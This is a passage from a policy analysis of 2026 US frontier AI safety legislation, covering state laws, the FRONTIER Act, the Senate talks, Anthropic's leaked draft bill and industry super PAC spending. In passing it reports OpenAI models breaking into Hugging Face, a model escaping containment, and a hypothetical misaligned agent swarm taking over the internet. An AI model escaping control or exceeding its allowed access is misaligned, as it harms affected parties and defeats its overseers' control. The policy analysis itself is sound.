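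Bullock (2026) makes the argument more fully in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thinks AI may require serious regulatory intervention within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing for complex national security work, and that Congress should start now because no agency can build the expertise in a few months. This is a good argument for federal action, but it doesn't show that states should do nothing in the meantime, and Bullock himself calls the state laws an important foundation.

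He also explains how federal agencies could improve duties that states already impose. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define these. Because each developer pays its own auditor, auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licences of those that fell short. Bullock has a similar complaint about California, where xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a barebones framework and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

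### Which tasks need federal capacity

Testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks is the task that most clearly needs federal help. Most of what existing state laws do is much simpler. A state needs no classified knowledge to make a company publish a safety plan, to receive incident reports, or to stop an employer from punishing a whistleblower. California's law has done all three since January 2026.

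Audits fall in between, because checking whether a company followed its own plan is fairly ordinary audit work, but judging whether the plan is good enough takes specialists. A state can require companies to hire specialists, as Massachusetts has proposed, though it would struggle to give those specialists secret information about weapons.

SB 1047 would have left most of the specialised work to developers and their auditors, so national security was a reason to question California's role in writing the guidance and audit rules, but not to oppose the whole bill. The argument is stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations, because evaluators without security clearances could miss a danger that a federal tester would recognise. They could still find dangers that don't require classified information to recognise.

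### What CAISI can and cannot do

The federal government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it is not a regulator. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. CAISI can publish guidance and test models that companies choose to share, but it has no power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release.

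Bullock explains that the June 2026 draft bill would have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of licensing auditors. Congress has not passed the draft, so CAISI still depends on companies' cooperation. A White House order in 2026 also called for tests of models' offensive cyber abilities before release, but it put the National Security Agency in charge and made the programme voluntary.

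The government has strong powers that Congress designed for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime that gave the company no due process. The episode weakens the claim that Washington already has the matter under control, because federal officials could stop a model but had no settled procedure for deciding when to do so.

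### Whether "federal only" meant no rules

The main objection to the federal defence is that Congress had passed no frontier safety law. When OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 to leave the matter to Washington, no federal law required it to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident, and none did by early December 2026. In Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that getting anything through Congress in a reasonable time had become "extremely difficult", although he also thought that AI would eventually need one consistent national policy.

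A company cannot make Congress act, so it may sincerely prefer federal rules that never arrive. But if it knows Congress is unlikely to act, it also knows that a state that defers to Congress will probably end up with no rules. Anthropic, which also doubted that Congress would act in time, judged SB 1047 on its merits.

Defenders of waiting can reply that state laws reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Bullock reports a common view that the June draft's transparency and audit rules would add little, because three states had similar ones. A member of Congress who believes that has less reason to push for a federal bill.

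State laws also gave Congress provisions to copy and something to bargain over. The June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted new federal duties in return for overriding state laws so that he could win over a Democrat. That trade would have made little sense if there had been no state laws to override. Trahan said she was motivated by the cyber capability of Anthropic's Mythos model. State laws therefore seem to have shaped the deal, while events made it urgent. There is little sign that state laws slowed Congress, which had also passed nothing in the two years before SB 53.

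### The bills OpenAI backed in 2024

OpenAI could at least say in 2024 that it supported federal legislation. It had backed three Senate bills:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have put the AI Safety Institute on a permanent legal footing.
- The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national pool of computing power and data for researchers.
- The NSF AI Education Act would have paid for scholarships and training.

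None of the three bills would have required OpenAI to test a model, publish a plan or report an incident. They would have placed little burden on the company, and it might have gained from a larger supply of trained researchers. A company hostile to any government involvement might have opposed a permanent testing institute, so OpenAI's support is some evidence that it accepted a role for government. But Axios (2024) reported that industry generally backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, so OpenAI's support did little to distinguish it from companies that wanted no binding rules.

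Senator Ted Cruz and a few other Republicans kept the act out of legislation that Congress had to pass. Cruz saw such bills as extending the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The June 2026 draft again proposed a legal basis for the institute and a national research resource, because Congress had enacted neither.

This thin record is partly excusable because the companies had few opportunities to support a federal bill that would bind them. Bullock describes most earlier bills as inoffensive, with many proposing to gather stakeholders and consider a voluntary scheme. Still, the companies could have proposed a binding bill themselves, as Anthropic eventually did.

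### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It had 45 sections, many of them on subjects such as schools and labour statistics. Its frontier provisions would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, tell the government about serious incidents, and undergo regular assessments by licensed outside organisations. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for the published documents. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors cited the need for greater uniformity as one of their main reasons for the bill.

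Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but found two weaknesses in the duties it imposed. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company might create a serious danger without breaking any law. It also did not make clear what would happen if an assessor found a company's precautions inadequate. The government could punish a company that failed to hire an assessor, but may have had no power to punish one that ignored the assessor's findings.

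Bullock's larger objection was to the three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption law had used this phrase, so it was unclear how courts would read it. He expected them to look at a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the draft might override the kind of chatbot law that had worried the Future of Privacy Forum.

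If Bullock is right, the draft would have affected much more than the three frontier safety laws. He thought it would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and California's AB 2013 on training data, which xAI was challenging in court. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. More capable models would probably make stricter laws politically possible between 2027 and 2029, and the draft would have blocked those laws in exchange for a framework designed in 2026.

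Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He said he would accept Congress overriding state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if it replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Legislators could therefore meet his objection with a narrower clause, since he was not simply defending state power.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the bargain

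Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a House bill that made roughly this exchange. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the education and labour provisions and limits preemption to the three subjects Bullock had named. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws to AI companies.

The act has three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also face the adequacy assessments at least every six months. Because the tiers depend partly on spending, they would cover a well-funded laboratory with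 few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold might miss.

The act would also close the gap in the state laws that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, because a loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape that week as a reason for the bill, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

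States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue a developer that broke the rules. This division of labour is sensible because it would leave the technical standards to federal officials but not make them the only enforcers.

Several problems remain:

- The preemption clause has no end date, whereas the June draft's block on state laws would have lasted three years. Massachusetts could not impose its evaluations unless Congress changed the law.
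- The clause bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". If the word covers only duties that states add later, the existing state laws survive. If it covers any duty beyond the federal ones, parts of those laws do not.
- Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.
- The act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although it would leave California's and Illinois's in place.
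- A developer would have to say how it planned to respond to an assessor's recommendations, but the act does not clearly penalise one that does too little. The government could step in if the danger became imminent.

Safety groups welcomed the bill with reservations. The advocacy group ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now told Capitol Releases that the sponsors had incorporated extensive feedback.

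Companies also have reason to like the act because it would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export controls for that purpose, as they arguably did with Fable 5, the developer could ask a court to set the restriction aside. An emergency order would last up to about 45 days at first and could then be renewed for 90 days at a time.

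### What companies said about the House bills

OpenAI responded more warmly to the bill than it had to SB 1047, but did not commit to supporting it. In July Lehane praised many provisions of the June draft. According to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), in September he asked Congress for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and said that several serious proposals were circulating. Praising several proposals together commits a company to less than endorsing one, because it can still object to whichever comes to a vote.

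The FRONTIER Act is a particularly good test of OpenAI's position on Massachusetts because it would require the kind of federal assessment the company said it would accept. Endorsing the assessment provisions and lobbying for them would largely answer the suspicion that OpenAI prefers whichever government is not about to act.

Other companies and trade groups were slow to take a public side on the act, despite its promise of a single national standard. Obernolte's announcement quoted six members of Congress but no frontier company or trade association. Google and Meta had reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium, which offered preemption without duties, but neither appeared in the announcement of this bill, which combined the two. Their absence is only weak evidence of reluctance, since sponsors choose whom to quote and companies often wait to see whether a bill has a chance.

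An endorsement would be hard to interpret, because the act would remove some state duties and add federal ones. The largest developers would face heavier duties overall, so a company that only wanted less regulation would have little reason to support the act in its present form. If a company supported the act and then lobbied to remove the assessments but not the preemption clause, that would be strong evidence for the charge.

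### The Senate negotiations

By September 2026 a federal law was most likely to come from the Senate, where Cruz was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse (2026) wrote that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was a large part of their motivation. The researcher had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The senators had not published the text, but frontier companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it.

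The senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The proposed duty was close in substance to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, with a federal official in place of California's attorney general. Companies' responses to it would have shown whether those that opposed SB 1047 objected to the duty itself or to a state imposing it.

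Negotiators soon disagreed over how far the bill should go, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made her concerns public, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Thune said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but President Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Nine days later, Thune described the president as "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

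Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of September that the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. Any committee vote would have to wait until the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

The political news outlet Punchbowl gave a different explanation for a delay. Its sources said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions. Newsquawk's summary is undated, so it is unclear whether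 the hold came before or after the standstill Cruz described.

Anthropic reportedly demanded mandatory disclosure, which would have made the bill stricter and preserved a requirement already in the state laws. Anthropic publishes such information anyway, so the duty would burden it less than a more secretive rival. It also reportedly demanded limits on the injunction power, which would have weakened the bill and helped Anthropic, whose model the Commerce Department had just forced off the market.

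Whether the second demand supports the charge depends on why Anthropic objected to the power, which the account does not make clear. If the problem was that the power was open-ended, with no hearing or time limit, legislators could have met the objection by copying the FRONTIER Act's procedures. But if Anthropic opposed any lasting federal power to stop a dangerous model, its objection was much more serious, and hard to reconcile with Amodei's December statement that Anthropic would support rules that could block a release.

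The report is also weak evidence that Anthropic sank the bill, because it comes second-hand from unnamed people who may have wanted to blame the company for a failure with several causes. In September the senators had blamed disagreement between the parties, and Trump's opposition would have been a problem whatever Anthropic did. But if the account is right, Anthropic was willing to delay a bill with binding duties to get different terms, and legislators could fairly ask exactly which wording it would accept.

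### Where the federal bills stand

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessments | Much the same, with tiers by size | Duty of care against catastrophic harm |
| Power to stop a model | No veto over release | Temporary emergency orders | Power to block unsafe models |
| Effect on state laws | Three-year block on laws specifically regulating model development | Block on new duties in three subjects, with no end date | Would override state AI laws |
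| Latest known stage | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In House committee, September 2026 | Talks stalled, autumn 2026 |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Anthropic's draft bill leaked, and the company promised to revise it after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

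No frontier safety bill had become federal law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then will expire. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but committees would have to start over.

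## Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic's staff had written and shown privately to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The spokesperson also said it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, a plan for federal law that Anthropic had released in June. Readers can therefore compare what the company requested in private with what it had requested in public.

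### What the draft would have done

The draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

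To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal department, agency or officer could have suspended a model's development, deployment or internal use.

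Independent evaluators would have registered with Commerce and periodically assessed each company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The companies could have paid them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny relays TechCrunch's doubt that this condition would keep money from influencing the evaluations. It rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract over a harsh one. The Massachusetts proposal goes further by forbidding evaluators to depend financially on the company.

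Developers would also have had to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure of risk, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. According to Stanciuc, it would not have overridden child safety or civil rights laws. The FRONTIER Act would limit states on much the same subjects, but Hashim noted that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

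The draft would have displaced much of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, all of which Anthropic says it helped to pass. It would probably also have blocked the evaluations in the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic was publicly praising in the same months that its federal staff were circulating the draft.

### A model that is dangerous, but not yet

Suppose evaluators test an unreleased model and conclude that it could guide a trained biologist through making a pathogen capable of killing thousands of people. The biologist would need scarce equipment and many months of work, and the evaluators know of nobody who is trying. The risk is foreseeable, comes from a listed cause and involves far more than 50 deaths, but it is hard to call imminent.

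Under the draft, the evaluators would not have to alert Commerce within 72 hours, because that duty covers only imminent risks. If Commerce learned of the finding anyway, it could argue in court that the risk would become imminent on the day of release. A judge might accept this, particularly if the developer planned to let people download the model, since the developer could not recall the copies. But if the model were closed, the judge could reason that the developer could withdraw it later if someone began to misuse it. If Commerce lost, the developer could release the model, and no state could suspend it on the same ground.

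Existing law gives the government no orderly way to stop this release either, since CAISI cannot block releases and the state laws mostly require disclosure. But officials could try export controls, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, without first proving to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Someone could also ask a state court to block the release, though Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, thought the draft would probably make such an order harder to get.

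It is unclear whether the draft would have barred the use of export controls. Politico's description of the ban on suspensions by other agencies suggests that it might have. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the proposed power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Both accounts could be right if export controls count as a restriction on who may use a model rather than a suspension. The restriction on Fable 5, however, had the effect of a suspension, so a developer in that position would have had a good argument in court that the ban applied.

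The FRONTIER Act might not stop the model in this example either, because its emergency orders also require an imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that the Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt the release first and defend the decision at a hearing afterward, whereas under Anthropic's draft the release could proceed until Commerce won in court.

### The draft beside Anthropic's public proposals

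Amodei set out the elements of the June framework in an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should treat frontier models somewhat as it treats aircraft. Models would have to undergo testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse a release that fell short of high safety standards.

Amodei went further in two essays on "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. It also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and for governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part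 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined federal legislation.

| | June framework, as Amodei listed it | Draft published in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | The government, with protections against favouritism | A federal judge, if Commerce proves its case | The government, through a defined procedure |
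| Who tests the models | A public agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Public agencies or bodies that they license |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Not listed | Left out | Required |
| Wait before a much more capable model may help to build others | Not listed | Left out | 60 to 90 days at first |
| State safety laws | Stay in force unless Congress is at least as rigorous | Overridden on three subjects | Free to go further in most areas |
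| Liability for harm | Not listed | State common law still applies | Existing liability stays, even for companies that comply |

Some of these gaps are easy to excuse. The draft could hardly have included a waiting period that Amodei first recommended in November. Cimino said that ideas such as those in the September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. This explanation is convincing for limits on the pace of development, some of which Amodei called legally difficult. It is less convincing for evaluators with employee-like access, because Anthropic had already promised to admit them voluntarily and had called on governments to require its competitors to do the same.

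The gaps between the draft and the June framework are harder to excuse, because the framework came first. In June, Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators and have them test models against set standards, but the draft had evaluators certify themselves. The framework allowed a model to be blocked for "unacceptable" risk, which would cover the dangerous pathogen adviser, while the draft required imminent risk. The framework's list also included automated research that could speed up other dangers. Hashim credits the draft with useful provisions on such research, but the draft did not make it a ground for blocking a model.

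The draft also did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law. According to Quartz (2026), the company had said in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. A federal law based on the draft would have been less rigorous but would still have overridden state rules. The spokesperson's statement that the bill represented the framework was therefore wrong on some of the most important points.

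### The critics' case

Hashim, who writes for the AI publication Transformer, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it set no standards for evaluators and made it hard to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock thought the draft's unlicensed auditors, like those under Illinois's law, would compete to be the cheapest and least demanding. This would matter more under the federal draft because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the evaluator a company chose might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

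The draft was also rigid. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counted as a safe model, and state laws would have been overridden, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI replied that a federal law that displaces many state laws should at least be able to evolve. Anthropic can't easily disagree, because Amodei complained in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances much faster.

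Calvin, who had catalogued the amendments to SB 1047 in 2024, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving it in use. This slightly overstates the imbalance, because Commerce would have needed evidence of a coming catastrophe to bring a case, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore it. Still, the wording would have let a judge accept that evidence and refuse the order because it would harm the developer and its customers too much.

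Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, also publicly criticised the draft, which would have overridden much of that law.

Mowshowitz (2026) gave a more mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describing the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. One strength is its whistleblower protections, since the House bill has none of its own. Hashim also preferred its provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment. But Mowshowitz thought the draft would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

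That comparison depends partly on what states would otherwise do. If they never went beyond the three existing laws, the draft's security rules and regular evaluations might be worth the exchange. If states were about to adopt much stronger laws, as Hashim expected, far more would be lost. The Massachusetts bill gives some support to that view, although it had not become law by early December.

### How Anthropic defended it

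Cimino replied to the criticism within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, so Anthropic had put its ideas into legislative language and shared the draft with a few offices. The draft did not contain everything the company hoped would become law.

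Anthropic's draft proposed a weaker power to block models than the one already in a bipartisan House bill. Companies normally show legislators less than their ideal bill, but negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's weaker opening proposal as a sign that the company would accept a compromise that he would not.

Cimino's best answer was that some members of Congress were deeply reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also limit state or federal regulation. Amodei gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. In the Senate talks, however, Maria Cantwell and some safety groups were pressing for a larger government role in reviewing models. A weaker blocking power might have won over some Republicans but lost some of the Democrats whose votes a bill would also need.

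On the blocking power, Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, while guarding against abuse. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Anthropic could meet much of this objection by changing its draft to let Commerce get a similar order, which the developer could contest afterwards.

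Cimino also pointed out that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. But California uses them to define the catastrophes that a company must plan for, however distant. The draft used them, together with the requirement of imminence, to set when the government could act. A high threshold does much less harm when it limits what companies must plan for than when it limits government action.

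Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was small, so a repeat would probably not meet the draft's threshold. But in September Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of AI agents, as misaligned as the one behind the break-in, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Commerce official who shared that fear could have told the judge that the risk was foreseeable, but perhaps not that it was imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

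He made a firmer promise on preemption, saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. That would answer part of the criticism and might let a state require evaluations like those in Massachusetts.

### What Amodei said afterwards

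Parts of the November essay, which is mainly about pacing, read like a reply to the critics. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That position would still allow some preemption, but it reverses the draft's approach on the subjects that matter most for frontier safety.

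The essay also restored the licensed evaluators and proposed letting the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Amodei still wanted a well-defined procedure, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported the blocking power but doubted that any procedure could avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. If Lifland is right, the burden of proof matters a great deal, because a government that must win a disputed scientific argument before acting will often fail to act.

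Anthropic backed the essay with some voluntary steps. It would try a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research and would delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that keeping the 14-day wait as AI came to automate research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These steps are a bigger commitment than an essay, but they are small compared with the legal duties Anthropic was proposing.

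EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei described the draft as something short of a formal bill and said he had not read it. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, but that the team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the wording on preemption was too broad. He also said that the company's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would personally join its lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months.

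### The company's aims and its control of its lobbying

The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid regulation altogether. No federal law required the measures in it, and a company that wanted no regulation would not have volunteered whistleblower protections or security rules stronger than those in the House bill.

The bill's weaknesses are mostly in the government's power to stop a model. The government had just used that power against Anthropic in the Fable 5 order, days after the company released the framework. Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration, which most likely explains the demanding court procedure. It may also explain the missing licences, since a company that distrusted the Commerce Department might not want it to choose the evaluators. But in June Amodei had asked for protections against political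 favouritism while keeping standards for evaluators, so Anthropic knew that a bill could have both.

The draft also resembles Anthropic's 2024 position on SB 1047, which was to allow state action before any harm only in narrow cases such as an imminent catastrophe. Amodei had since said publicly that it was time for stronger rules. The staff who wrote the bill may have returned to a position that he no longer held.

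Amodei's account fits that possibility, and nothing in the public record contradicts his statement that he had not read the text. But not having read it is a weak defence. He says he wrote most of the company's letter on SB 1047 himself, yet two years later, with far more at stake, his staff gave Congress a complete bill he had not read. The mistake was also not just one employee's, since the spokesperson endorsed the text on the day it leaked and Anthropic promised changes only after public criticism. Without the leak, the offices that received the draft would have had every reason to treat it as the company's position.

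Calvin listed the draft among nine actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied in October that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including the draft. He contrasted these with choices that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as helping to pass SB 53, and said the company had argued for a stronger version of that law than California adopted. This record makes it less likely that the draft revealed a settled plan to weaken regulation, but it does not help a congressional office decide whether the next text Anthropic sends will match what Amodei has written.

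Bot Mutiny notes that Politico did not identify the offices or report any plan to introduce the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic meant it to replace the FRONTIER Act or to influence the Senate talks. Publishing the revised text would resolve much of this uncertainty. Amodei's description of the October draft as a mistake will be much easier to believe if the revised text would license evaluators, let the government act against unacceptable risks before they become imminent, and leave states free to go further.

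## Opposition through trade associations and political committees

Anthropic is responsible for the October draft because its own staff wrote it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a trade association or political committee fights a bill and the company itself says little. The charge includes opposition "through others", but every large company has connections to people it does not control.

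### When someone else's opposition counts

Whether a group's opposition counts as a company's own depends partly on whether the company knew what the group was doing, whether it could object, and whether it did.

| Connection | Did the company know? | Could it object? | What would count as objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade association it belongs to | Almost certainly, once the association has published its position | Yes, though other members may outvote it | Giving legislators a different position in its own name, or leaving |
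| A super PAC that its president or investors fund | It knows the aims and the advertisements, but perhaps not the plans | It can't easily forbid private donations, but it can disagree in public | Saying which aims or campaigns it rejects |
| A group it funds itself | Yes | Yes, by setting conditions or refusing to give again | Using that power |

A company that knew about a group's opposition to a bill and could have objected, but didn't, bears some responsibility for the result. Its responsibility is greatest when it funded the group. Meta, for example, has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees, so it is fair to attribute their campaigns to Meta.

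Political spending by a company's investors is the weakest evidence of the company's own position. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, so treating its donations as theirs would attribute the same political spending to two companies that have fought each other in court.

### The associations that opposed SB 1047

TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belonged to TechNet, and Google and Meta belonged to CCIA. Several of these companies took milder positions in their own names.

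All the member companies must have known what their associations were doing, and any of them could have written to the legislature to disagree. Anthropic in effect did so when it asked for amendments in its own letters. TechNet's opposition is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's views, although Anthropic's dues helped pay for it.

Meta is harder to excuse because the "concerns" it registered did not contradict CCIA's outright opposition, so legislators could reasonably assume that the association spoke for Meta too. OpenAI had taken no public position when TechNet was already fighting the bill, but it opposed the bill in its own letter of 21 August. After that, TechNet's lobbying added nothing to the evidence of OpenAI's opposition.

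Overlapping membership can also make opposition look broader than it is. Meta belonged to CCIA, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC, which all opposed New York's RAISE Act, so counting the groups as three separate opponents would count Meta three times.

Members can break with an association when they want to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with TechNet over the Illinois audit.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. In 2025, it and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, spent $10 million campaigning for such preemption, which was also the aim of that year's failed moratorium.

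The network is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward allies in both parties. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The writer Molly White notes on her site, Citation Needed, that Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, which makes the original source of some of the money hard to trace.

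Reports of the network's funds vary because they differ in what they include. Leading the Future (2026) declared in a filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million between 15 August and 31 December 2025, and had $39.3 million left. According to NOTUS (2026), the committee put the total for the second half of the year at $125 million, including affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The filing is better evidence, but it covers only the main committee.

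The largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, according to FEC filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

By mid-October 2026, the Leading the Future network had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million (29%) to oppose a single candidate in New York, and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

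In South Carolina, American Mission and Building the Future, a pro-data-centre committee in the same network, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the US Senate. She lost by more than four percentage points. Building the Future spent $2.51 million of that total, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The committee had reported no donations up to 30 September, so its filings to that date do not show who funded the spending.

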